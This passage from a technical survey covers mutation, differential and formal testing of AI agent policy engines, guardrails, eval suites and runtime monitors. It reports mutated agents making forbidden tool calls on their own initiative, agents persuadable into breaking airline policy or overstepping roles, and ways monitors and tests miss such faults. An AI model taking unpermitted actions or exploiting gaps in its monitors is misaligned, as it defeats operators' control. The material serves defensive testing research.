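The suite killed 51% of these mutants, although it had caught every planted fault. Some survivors are equivalent mutants or affect fields that no rule uses, and others are in code that the tests never run. Shaw sorted the survivors by reading the code and found two important gaps. The authored cases did not detect when the gateway or the proxy stopped reporting the source of a call's authority, though some generated cases did. No case detected when the gateway lost the details of a delegated call, because the suite never sends it such details.

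Some surviving mutants removed the proxy's protection against JSON text with duplicate fields. The suite stores its cases as Python dictionaries, which cannot hold duplicate fields, so adding more dictionary cases would never kill those mutants. The tests would have to send raw text.

### Agreement between two engines

The decision point uses its second engine as a test oracle that runs on every call. Shaw measured how well this works with 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, of which 343 loaded:

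| Mutated code | Mutants that loaded | Engines disagreed on some case | Survived every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA rules | 173 | 121 (70%) | 45 (26%) |
| Python engine | 63 | 56 (89%) | 3 (5%) |
| Shared code | 107 | 51 (48%) | 38 (36%) |
| All | 343 | 228 (66%) | 86 (25%) |

The remaining 29 mutants caused an error, prevented the policy from compiling, changed only the arguments that the call should use, or gave a decision that contradicted an authored case.

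Shaw says that a disagreement between the engines fails closed, because the decision point then gives no decision. But under Oathpost's rules, the fail mode determines what happens to a call without a usable decision. With the default setting, the call would presumably go ahead with an alert.

Agreement between the engines is a weaker check on the code they share. Python helper functions prepare data for both engines, for example by converting different spellings of a file path into one form. If a faulty helper fails to recognise one spelling of a forbidden path, both engines receive the same wrong data. Both will then allow the call, even if their own code is correct, and comparing their answers will not reveal the fault.

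Only a test whose expected answer was chosen independently can catch such a fault, and five mutants of the shared code were caught only by such tests. The engines disagreed on 51 other mutants, probably because they do not use every helper in the same way.

The comparison also leaves out argument rewrites, which are changes that the interception point makes on instruction from the decision point, such as removing an access key. Seven mutants changed only these rewrites. Four were in the OPA rules and would have had no effect in practice, because Oathpost takes its rewrites from the Python engine. The three in the Python engine could have caused a wrong rewrite without any warning. The test suite caught all seven because it also compares rewrites.

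The interception points could all agree on a decision and still be wrong. One of the five integers that exposed the hook's fault was −2⁶³ − 1. Shaw reports that the other interception points denied it under the rule that allows at most 100 results, although it is far below 100. The engines may be designed to reject integers that do not fit in 64 bits, or both may be wrong. The generated case has no expected decision, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

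The authored cases flagged 243 engine mutants, and adding the 1,360 generated cases raised the total only to 249. But the generated cases also found the study's only real defect, which was in the hook rather than the engines. A developer who judged the generated cases only by the engine mutants might have discarded them.

Two programs can make the same mistake even if they share no code. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students to write the same missile-defence program separately for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Across a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Some students, for example, had made the same errors in geometry.

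Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They found 429 shared failures, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had used the wrong circle in the same two conditions. Majority votes among three programs still failed less often than single programs, averaging 131 failures per million tests compared with 387.

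These counts overstate how many faults a comparison would miss, because two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers. Still, they are a warning to developers who plan to have a language model write a second policy engine. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) studied 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

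### One developer and one product

Shaw built Oathpost and its test suite, chose the faults and analysed the results. The planted faults therefore reflect what one person thought might go wrong, and faults chosen by another developer could produce a very different detection rate. The test cases are also synthetic and use a policy designed for testing, so they cannot show how often Oathpost would fail in real use.

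Shaw did not remove equivalent mutants, so the survival rates are upper bounds on the share of harmful mutants that the tests missed. For instance, most of the surviving changes to the OPA rules appear to be equivalent. But the bounds apply only to these mutants, and the tests could miss a larger share of real faults.

The large-integer fault is the study's strongest result because it depends least on these choices. Shaw traced it to a specific error in the code and reproduced it with the hook alone. Other researchers can recalculate the study's figures from the published data, but they can't repeat the experiments until Shaw releases Oathpost's source code.

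### Differential tests of other agent software

Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, compared results on their way back from a tool, whereas Shaw compared requests on their way to one. The study passed 18 fixed tool results through agent software from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and LangChain, and checked whether information a program might need was still available. In 13 cases, at least one framework preserved that information and another did not. Google's framework preserved it in every main test.

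One test result had "deny" in its structured data and "allow" in its text. A program that read the text passed to the model would get "allow" under OpenAI's default settings and "deny" with a documented setting switched on. A similar setting in LangChain's software passed both values, so a program could detect the conflict. Patodiya used invented data and no live model, so the study does not show that an agent would act on the wrong value.

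Some of the differences may be harmless. OpenAI's software often added empty values for optional fields that were missing from the original. When Patodiya treated missing and empty fields as equivalent, 18 of the software's 21 failures on rich content, such as images and linked files, disappeared. Whether such a change counts as a fault depends on what the receiving program needs.

Patodiya also tested the study's own oracle with 12 planted faults and 12 harmless changes. The oracle accepted all the harmless changes but missed one fault, in which the text of two embedded documents was swapped. After a repair, it caught all 12 faults in a new set, though 12 faults are too few to estimate its accuracy. The repair also changed the main result, raising the number of differences found between frameworks from 11 to 13.

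Differential tests can also check a guardrail's verdicts. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrites the same action in several forms, such as a normal tool call or a shell command, and tests whether guardrails give the same verdict. Frontier models used as guardrails were hardly affected, but the false-positive rates of four of five specialised guardrails shifted by 21 to 47 percentage points. A gateway that translates calls into another form could therefore change a classifier's verdicts even if the translation loses no information.

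*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol to prevent inconsistent enforcement. The protocol converts requests from different interfaces into a standard description of their effects and checks each action again just before it takes effect.

Just as Oathpost's engines can share a faulty helper, two MCP applications can share a faulty library, and comparing the applications may then reveal nothing. *MCPGuard* (2026) instead compares the official MCP libraries with the protocol's specification to find checks that the libraries should perform but don't. Applications that use these libraries also lack those checks unless their developers add them.

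## Experiments that mutate an agent's permissions and instructions

An agent's configuration includes its instructions, the tools it may use and the other agents it can pass work to. A careless edit to any of these can create a fault even if the surrounding code stays the same. In two studies from November 2026, researchers deliberately edited agent configurations to see whether test suites would detect the changes. They did not change the software that runs the agent, whereas Shaw mutated a policy engine's code.

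### Mutating an airline's customer service

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) used ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. In each workflow, several agents share the work. The configuration lists which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which other agents it can hand a conversation to.

In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's airline example, a triage agent receives every message and hands it to one of two specialists. The FAQ agent can look up answers to common questions, and the seat-booking agent can change a passenger's seat. Each specialist can hand the conversation back to the triage agent. The workflow has three agents, two permitted pairings of an agent with a tool, four forbidden pairings and four handoffs. This makes 13 items to test, which they call obligations.

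The researchers made 35 mutants of the airline workflow using 14 kinds of change. One mutant removes the handoff from the triage agent to the FAQ agent. Passengers can still change seats, so tests of seat changes pass, but the triage agent tells anyone with a question that no FAQ agent is available.

Another mutant lets the FAQ agent use the seat-changing tool. The agents still answer questions and change seats, so a test suite that checks only whether they complete these tasks would pass. But the FAQ agent can now change bookings, and in the experiment it sometimes did so on its own initiative.

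### Three kill criteria

Kahani and Bagherzadeh define three ways for a test to kill a mutant:

| Criterion | The test kills the mutant if |
|---|---|
| Coordination (K-Struct) | The set of tools called, calls blocked or handoffs made differs from the original's |
| Outcome (K-Outcome) | The agent completes a task it used to refuse, or the reverse, or the order of its steps changes |
| Safety (K-Safety) | The mutant successfully makes a tool call that the original workflow forbids |

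Removing the handoff to the FAQ agent meets the first two criteria, because a question no longer leads to a handoff or a lookup. Making the lookup tool return an error meets only the outcome criterion, because the agent can no longer answer but may still call the tool, so the coordination looks the same. If the FAQ agent changes a seat, that meets the safety criterion even if the passenger gets a normal reply.

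Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test kills the mutant if at least two of its three runs meet the criterion. This rule can miss rare violations. If a mutant makes a forbidden call in a third of runs, a test has only a 26% chance of killing it.

The rule can also produce false kills under the other two criteria, which compare each run with the original's most common behaviour. An unchanged agent that follows its usual path in 60% of runs would have a 35% chance of counting as killed. Comparing the original with a second set of its own runs would measure how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that rate.

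### How many mutants the suites caught

The ten workflows have 403 obligations. The 14 kinds of change produced 1,873 mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested 1,084 of them, limiting the number of each kind per workflow to control costs. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini.

The experiments compared four test suites. The full suite has one test for every obligation. The developer-style suite covers agents within two handoffs of the entry point, along with the tools those agents may use. The task-style suite checks that each agent can be reached and can use one of its tools. The random suite tests a random 10% of the obligations. The three smaller suites are baselines that imitate common testing habits, but no developer wrote them for real use.

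| Suite | Coordination (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-style | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The safety column has far fewer mutants because a forbidden call succeeded only when the change permitted a forbidden tool or replaced a permitted tool with a forbidden one. The best baseline missed 78 of these 177 mutants.

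Detection varied widely with the kind of change. The last column below gives the lowest and highest baseline scores across all ten workflows under the outcome criterion:

| Change | Mutants in the airline example | Share caught by baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a handoff | 4 | 56–77% |
| Redirect a handoff | 4 | 39–68% |
| Reverse a handoff | 0 | 66–86% |
| Add a handoff | 3 | 49–55% |
| Take away a permitted tool | 2 | 71–100% |
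| Replace a permitted tool with another | 2 | 65–96% |
| Make a tool return errors or malformed data | 4 | 11–73% |
| Rename a tool | 2 | 87–100% |
| Permit a forbidden tool | 4 | 49–62% |
| Forbid a permitted tool | 2 | 62–97% |
| Delete a restriction | 4 | 19–28% |
| Remove an agent | 2 | 79–100% |
| Swap two agents' instructions | 0 | 44–63% |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 2 | 27–38% |

Changes that take away something the agent needs are mostly easier to catch, because some ordinary task stops working. The baselines generally scored lowest on deleted restrictions, at 0.19 to 0.28, although the random suite scored even lower on faulty tools.

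### The perfect score

The full suite has a perfect score because of how Kahani and Bagherzadeh calculated it, as they acknowledge. A mutant counts only if at least one test of a relevant obligation kills it, and the full suite contains all of those tests. The calculation therefore excludes from the denominator any mutant that the full suite misses, much as Bhardwaj's proposed rule for equivalent mutants in AgentAssay could. Under the coordination criterion, 101 of the 1,084 mutants were excluded for this reason. These may include both mutants equivalent to the original and real faults that none of the tests exposes.

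The mutations also favour the full suite because most of them alter items on the same list that its tests are based on. Neither the mutants nor the tests would cover a fault in something the list leaves out, such as the arguments an agent passes to a permitted tool.

False kills could widen the gap further. If random variation makes the full suite "kill" a harmless mutant, that mutant counts in the denominator, and a smaller suite that misses it scores lower.

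Suite size also matters, because the full suite has about ten times as many tests as the random one. The random suite still caught nearly half of the mutants under the coordination criterion. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the gap on restrictions to the full suite's tests of forbidden pairings, which they say no other suite has. But 248 of the 403 obligations are forbidden pairings, so a 10% random sample should contain about 25 such tests. Comparing suites of equal size would show more clearly how much the choice of tests matters.

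### What deleting a restriction does

Under Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition of this mutation, deleting the restriction on a tool leaves the tool unavailable, because the agent also needs explicit permission to use it. But they write in their introduction that deleting the restriction on the FAQ agent would let it change seats, and they interpret the low scores for deleted restrictions as showing that ordinary tests rarely detect when an agent gains a dangerous permission.

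The results support the definition. None of the 126 mutants with a deleted restriction made a successful forbidden call, while 116 of the 126 mutants in which the forbidden tool became permitted did. These workflows did not behave as if everything not explicitly forbidden was permitted. In a system that does, deleting a restriction could still be dangerous.

The tests that killed these mutants may therefore have detected only that the software no longer recorded a blocked call. But if an agent never tries a forbidden tool, deleting the restriction should not change what it does. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), prompts designed to provoke forbidden calls succeeded for only 23 of the same 248 pairings, and for none of the four in the airline example. Yet the full suite killed 91 of the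 126 mutants under the coordination criterion. The two studies may have used different prompts, but some of these kills could also be due to random variation.

The mutation also has no obvious counterpart in the SDK. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes a list of tools that each agent can call, but no list of tools it must not call. In all ten workflows, the permitted and forbidden pairings add up to the number of possible pairings, so the restrictions appear to cover every tool that the developer did not give to an agent. A developer is more likely to mistakenly add a tool to the wrong agent's list, which corresponds to permitting a forbidden tool.

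The baselines caught between 49% and 62% of those mutants under the outcome criterion. These figures and the safety scores of 0.401 to 0.559 are better evidence that ordinary tests miss dangerous permissions than the scores for deleted restrictions are.

In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) found a similar pattern with different faults. They put 25 faults into the instructions of agents for banks, insurers and healthcare providers, then ran 180 test suites written by language models. Depending on which model wrote the suites, 95–98% exposed an agent that ignored a required regulation, but only 18–35% exposed one that overstepped its role. Luong and Sanyal inserted five faults at a time and did not run an unmodified agent for comparison, so some failures may have had other causes.

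### Seven defects in an airline agent

A suite can also contain the right test and still fail to reveal a fault because averaging hides that test's result. Yadav (2026) studied this problem in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and updates a company's database.

Yadav compared two main suites for the benchmark's airline agent. One is the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks. For the other, a language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and the agent's tool descriptions, then wrote three scenarios for each: a routine request, an unusual case, and a legitimate request that resembles an attempt to break the rules. To compare suites of equal size, Yadav also drew 20 random subsets from the 90 generated scenarios, each containing 50 scenarios.

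The unmodified agent passed 50% of the hand-written tasks and 88% of the generated scenarios. Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time, and ran each scenario once per version. Under a rule chosen before the experiment, a suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero.

The table gives the drop in pass rate, in percentage points, for each defect. A negative number means the pass rate rose. The ceiling is the largest drop the defect could cause through the scenarios known to involve it.

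| Defect | Hand-written: drop | Hand-written: ceiling | Generated: drop | Generated: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | −6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reverse one policy condition | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the cancellation tool | −4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Rename a tool's parameter | 12 | – | 10 | – |
| Always transfer the customer to a person | −2 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | 14 | – | 2 | 49 |
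| Keep only the last four turns of conversation | −8 | – | −4 | – |

The full generated suite detected one of the seven defects, the forced transfers. The hand-written suite detected none, and no defect was detected by more than half of the 20 smaller generated suites. Two defects lowered the pass rate on the hand-written suite by more than 10 points, but the confidence intervals for both drops included zero.

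### The ceiling b/N

Suppose a suite has N scenarios, and b of the scenarios that involve a defective part pass before the defect is introduced. At worst, the defect makes all b fail, so the most it can lower the pass rate through those scenarios is

ceiling = b/N

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involve the cancellation tool, but the unmodified agent passed only three of them. Removing the tool can therefore lower the pass rate by at most 3/50, or 6 points. In the generated suite, 12 of the 90 scenarios involve the tool and the agent passed eight, so the pass rate can fall by at most 8/90, or about 9 points. The detection threshold is 10 points, so neither suite can detect the missing tool from its direct effects.

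That happened in the hand-written suite. All three tasks failed without the tool, but the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because five more of the other tasks passed. Yadav ran each task only once, so those gains were probably chance. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent had improved slightly, even though it could no longer cancel a booking.

Adding unrelated scenarios makes this worse. In a suite of 1,000, the pass rate would fall by 0.8 percentage points if all eight passing scenarios that involve cancellations failed. If a suite instead grows without changing its mix of scenarios, b grows in proportion to N and the ceiling stays the same. The estimate still becomes more precise, so a tester could use a lower threshold.

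Yadav calculated a ceiling for five airline defects, and four of them had ceilings of 10 points or less on every suite with relevant scenarios. The count falls to three at a threshold of 9 points, two at 8 and one at 5. But a 5-point threshold would have let the generated suite detect only one more defect, the renamed parameter. The confidence intervals for the hand-written suite extended about 15 points in each direction, so the tests were too imprecise to establish most small drops. Repeating them would have been cheap, since all 1,120 airline conversations and their grading cost $3.17.

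A tester can calculate the ceiling before changing the agent, so it is useful for finding gaps. For the deleted cancellation rule, the generated suite had a ceiling of zero because none of its scenarios covered the rule. The booking system would not catch a violation either. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline's policy warns twice that the system does not enforce the cancellation rules.

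Faulty tasks can also lower the ceiling, because a task that no agent can pass adds nothing to b. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. If some of these faults remain in τ²-bench, they may help explain why the unmodified agent passed only half of the hand-written tasks.

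The ceiling applies only to the scenarios that a tester has linked to a defect. Only nine generated scenarios mention transfers to a person, but an agent that always transfers customers can also fail scenarios that don't mention transfers. This is how the pass rate could fall by 14 points despite a ceiling of 10. A low ceiling therefore suggests that a suite's coverage may be weak, but it doesn't prove that the suite will miss a defect.

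### Analyses chosen after the results

Yadav chose the remaining analyses after seeing the main results, so they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. In one, Yadav scored each defect using only the scenarios that involve it. Without the cancellation tool, the pass rate on those scenarios fell by 43 points in the hand-written suite and 67 points in the generated one, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

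The hand-written figure is probably too high. When Yadav ran those seven tasks three more times, the agent without the tool passed none of 21 attempts, and the unmodified agent passed only three, all on the same task. The drop was therefore 14 points, and two of the three original passes were probably lucky. With one reliable pass instead of three, the ceiling for the whole suite would be 2 points instead of 6.

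The pass rate rose by 31 points on the 13 hand-written tasks that involve the deleted cancellation rule. Yadav explains that the unmodified agent had applied the rule too strictly and refused valid requests. An average over all the tasks can hide improvements like this as well as failures.

Scoring each part of the suite separately is easiest when developers know what they changed. After an unannounced model update, they would have to check every part, and so many comparisons would probably produce false alarms. The generated suite also has only three scenarios per requirement, which is too few to measure a pass rate well.

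Forcing transfers raised the share of hand-written conversations that ended in a transfer from 36% to 84%, yet the pass rate rose by 2 points. This shows a different weakness, which is that many tasks check only the final state of the database. Transferring the customer to someone else leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does this, or does nothing at all, passes these tasks when the right response is to refuse a request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks in the original τ-bench.

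In the generated suite, the forced transfers lowered the pass rate by 22 points when a language model judged the conversations and by 7 points under the database checks. The judge is not a reliable standard either, since its verdicts matched those of the database checks only 75% of the time (κ = 0.21). The same model also served as the agent and the simulated customer, so all three may share blind spots.

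Yadav repeated two of the defects with a retail agent. Removing the tool for exchanging products broke all six previously passing tasks that needed it, but the total number of passing tasks rose from 20 to 21 out of 48. Forced transfers lowered the pass rate on the hand-written suite by 17 points, enough to count as a detection, although no task in that suite was linked to transfers.

Another comparison suggests that including unusual scenarios helps detect defects. A suite of 30 routine airline scenarios detected none of the seven defects, while five of 20 mixed suites of the same size detected the forced transfers. The mixed suites also covered different requirements, so the variety of scenarios may not explain the whole difference.

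### Safety evaluations with one overall pass rate

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant as killed if one test's result changes, whereas Yadav requires the average over the whole suite to fall by more than 10 points. One failed test would lower the pass rate by 7.7 points in the airline workflow, which has 13 obligations, and by only 0.6 in the largest workflow, which has 167. Even with the full suite, Yadav's rule could therefore miss a mutant that Kahani and Bagherzadeh's rule would count as killed.

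Safety evaluations often combine different risks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested agents on 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Thirteen of the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. If an update made an agent fail all 13 tasks that it had previously passed, its overall pass rate would fall by only 8 percentage points. The institutes also recorded how agents failed, which helps because the pass rate counts refusing a harmless request and sending private data to a stranger equally as failures.

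A forbidden action may leave the pass rate unchanged. If the FAQ agent makes a forbidden seat change that the passenger requested, the task still succeeds, however many tests trigger the violation. Kirgis and colleagues found that two models with about the same score on τ-bench's airline tasks differed roughly fourfold in how often customers could persuade them to break the airline's policy.

Stricter scoring solves part of the problem by making occasional violations much more visible. *BARC-Bench* (2026) reports the share of tasks on which an agent commits no safety violation in five attempts. An agent that avoids violations in 95% of its attempts at each task would score about 77%, assuming independent attempts. But a defect that affects only three of 50 tasks still can't lower this score by more than 6 points.

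Evaluators could instead report forbidden actions separately for each rule, along with the number of tests that gave the agent a real opportunity to break it. In their earlier study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restriction as tested only if the software records an explicit event, such as a blocked call or a refusal. A run in which the agent never considers the forbidden tool provides little evidence about whether the restriction works. The number of tests also matters because three tests without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of 63%.

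## Monitors and policy engines checked against formal models and injected faults

An executable formal model can serve as a test oracle for any input it covers. The model is a short program that defines how the production code should behave, written in a language that also lets developers prove theorems about it. Testers run random inputs through the model and the production code and investigate every difference. Oathpost's two policy engines check each other in a similar way, but a model is a stronger reference because its developers have proved some of its properties.

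### Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for authorization policies, which determine what an application's users may do. Cedar allows an action if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. In a sample to-do application, one policy lets people do anything with lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model written in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, while the parts of the production code it covers have about 11,600 lines of Rust. The developers proved, for example, that a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy and that the order of policies never matters.

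The longest proof concerns the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them. The proof shows that if a policy passes and requests have the expected format, evaluating the policy never causes a type error. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, so if a `forbid` policy misspells an attribute name, a request it should block can go through under a `permit` policy. The validator catches the misspelling beforehand.

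Random tests compare the Rust code with the model in three steps:

1. A generator creates a schema, which lists the types of users, resources and actions. It then creates data, policies and requests that fit the schema.
2. The test sends these to both the Lean model and the Rust code.
3. If the answers differ, a developer works out which program is wrong.

Each set of tests runs for six hours a day, and most sets try millions of inputs. The model is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

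The quality of the inputs matters more than their number. If the generator created policies and data independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. Even when the data matched the policies, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%. Line coverage did not reveal the problem, because the tests could run every line even if most inputs were uninteresting.

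| Method | What it checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Properties of the Lean model | 4 |
| Differential testing | The Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
| Differential testing | The Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Writing out a policy and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 8 |
| Property-based testing | Policies that pass the validator cause no type errors | 3 |

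Testing found 21 bugs, 11 of them without the model. The other ten were disagreements between the model and the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues attribute two of these to the Rust code and one to the model, which rejected a valid network address. They describe the other seven only as differences. In one, the two programs measured string length in different units, and the developers dropped the feature because it would confuse users.

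Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three required malformed input, which the generators could not produce, and three were in functions that no test called. The other three required inputs that the generators rarely produced or happened not to produce. One of these was an error in the Rust version of the `in` operator, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. The proofs could not reveal it because they cover only the Lean model. Another made the validator loop forever, and the developers found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

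More testing can find only bugs triggered by inputs that the generator can produce. If one input in ten million triggers a bug, a run of five million independent inputs has a 61% chance of missing it, but a month of such runs, one per day, would almost certainly find it. If the generator always produces valid policies, no number of runs would find a bug that requires malformed text.

Cedar's developers considered deploying code generated from the Lean model, which would have let them prove the deployed program correct. They chose not to because generated code is hard to debug and few programmers know Lean. Writing the production code in Rust also let them optimise it. *Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar was 43 to 81 times as fast on three example applications as Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine that Oathpost uses.

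### Mutated access-control policies

Even a correct engine will apply a policy that its operator wrote incorrectly. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, Martin and Xie (2007) therefore mutated the policies rather than the engine. They used XACML, a standard policy language in which each rule has a target (the requests it covers), an optional condition and an effect (permit or deny).

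The fault model has two classes of error. Eight kinds of mutation imitate typos, which can make a target or condition always true or always false. Three more imitate errors of logic, such as reversing a rule's effect or choosing the wrong method for combining rules or policies. In one example, the first rule denies three users access to a document and the second permits everyone. The policy works because the first rule that applies determines the decision. If the policy instead used the method in which any "permit" wins, all requests would succeed.

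Martin and Xie made 906 mutants of 11 policies and tested them with three sets of requests:

| Requests | Average number per policy | Average rule coverage | Average share of mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 89% | 47% |
| Random, reduced without losing coverage | 3.6 | 89% | 38% |
| Targeted at each rule | 5.6 | 99% | 59% |

The targeted requests covered almost every rule but killed only 59% of the mutants. Random requests did worst on a policy for managing a conference. None of the 50 reached any rule, so they killed none of the 82 mutants, while 15 targeted requests killed 79.

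The comparison somewhat favours the targeted requests, because one of the 11 kinds of mutation in the test reverses a rule's effect. The tool that generated these requests also reversed each rule's effect, then looked for a request whose answer changed.

Martin and Xie calculated mutation scores by dividing the number of killed mutants by the number of all mutants, including equivalent ones, so the true scores may be higher. The tests killed fewer than 11% of the mutants with a different combining method, probably in part because the method matters only when rules or policies that apply to the same request disagree. An analysis tool flagged fewer than 1% of all mutants as possibly equivalent, but it could not analyse every combining method or any mutated condition.

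This kind of mutation testing only compares each mutant's answers with the original policy's, so it doesn't need a formal statement of what the policy should do. Martin and Xie note that such a statement is often unavailable. But someone still has to check whether the original policy's answers are right, which is a good reason to prefer six well-chosen requests to 50 random ones.

### NASA's Copilot monitors

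Monitors can have faults too. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that a monitor can protect a safety-critical system only if people can trust the monitor itself. Copilot, which NASA developed with the company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace, turns a short specification into a monitor written in C. Its developers have to show that the specification expresses what they intended and that the C code follows it.

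In *Experience Report*, Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012) tested the C code compiled from Copilot programs. Their tool generated a random Copilot program and input values, compiled and ran the program, and compared its output with that of an interpreter, a few hundred lines of code that define what Copilot programs mean. The tool tested about 1,000 programs a minute and usually found bugs within the first tens or hundreds. In some of these bugs, the interpreter produced values before it had read the variables they depended on. The tests also raised false alarms when the compiled program and the interpreter rounded numbers differently, so Pike and colleagues allowed small differences.

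At the time, Copilot had two separate code generators. Pike and colleagues used a model checker, which examines every possible behaviour of a program within some limit, to prove that both generators' code gave the same results for a chosen number of steps. This proof would not detect a mistake that affected both generators' code in the same way.

Laurent, Goodloe and Pike (2015), in *Assuring the Guardians*, addressed the specifications instead. They used k-induction, which proves that a property P holds at every step of a program's run. It first checks the opening steps. It then checks that whenever P holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next:

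P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ)

Here s₀ to sₖ are states of the program, and T(s, s′) means that the program can move from s to s′.

For example, suppose a counter starts at 1 and rises by one at each step. The tool cannot directly prove that the counter never equals 0, because it has not ruled out the value −1, which satisfies the property but leads to 0 at the next step. However, it can prove that the counter is always positive, which implies the original property.

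Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the proof treats integers as unlimited. A real 8-bit counter would return to 0 after reaching 255. Oathpost's large-integer fault also arose because two components handled numeric limits differently.

Laurent and colleagues applied the method to a voting algorithm that had flown on a small unmanned aircraft. The algorithm picks the only value that could have more than half the votes, which helps when some of a monitor's inputs are faulty. They proved for ten inputs that no other value could have a majority. For a version that reads votes one at a time, their proof covered any number of votes but allowed only two possible values.

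Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) returned to the C code in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove that each generated monitor behaves exactly as its specification requires. In their thermostat example, the monitor averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. The tool proves that the specification and the C code start in matching states. It then proves that if they match before a step and receive the same input, they take the same action and still match afterwards. Together, these proofs show that the code follows the specification in runs of any length.

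Scott and colleagues tried the tool on programs from Copilot's own test suite and found several bugs, including unsafe use of memory. In one case, the C code gave the sign of 0 as 1 instead of 0. Copilot's developers have fixed all the bugs. Pike and colleagues had tested older code generators, so we can't conclude that random testing would have missed these bugs.

To rely on the proof, users have to trust the C compiler, the tool's own models of C and Copilot, and the code that responds to an alarm. The tool also treats each operation on decimal numbers as an unknown function, so it proves that both programs apply the same operations in the same order but doesn't check what those operations compute.

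NASA used CopilotVerifier on experimental drones' monitors, which warned of dangerous changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team combined the proofs with random tests for crashes and excessive time or memory use. CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build, so this level of assurance need not take the many years that some verified compilers took.

### A verified monitor as a reference

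Some monitors evaluate a specification directly instead of generating code from it. Schneider, Basin and colleagues (2019), in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, proved such a monitor correct once, for all the specifications it supports. Their logic can express rules about both time limits and individual objects. For example, a rule that every report on an incident needs an approval for the same incident within the previous ten minutes is

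□ ∀i. report(i) → ⧫[0,10] approval(i)

The symbol □ means "at every point in time", and ⧫[0,10] means "at some point in the last ten minutes". The variable i links the approval to the right incident. Ferrando's monitors could not match approvals to incidents after the incident field was gone.

Schneider and colleagues extracted a program from the proof and used it for differential testing, which exposed discrepancies in the outputs of unverified monitors. A discrepancy between two unverified monitors shows only that at least one is wrong or that they interpret the specification differently. Comparison with a verified monitor makes it much easier to tell which is the case, provided that both monitors receive equivalent inputs.

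*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) reports that the verified monitor uses a simplified version of the algorithm in MonPoly. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to check their own monitor. Simple algorithms are easier to verify but often slower, so Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later verified a monitor with optimisations borrowed from databases, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*.

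### Faults injected into AI agents

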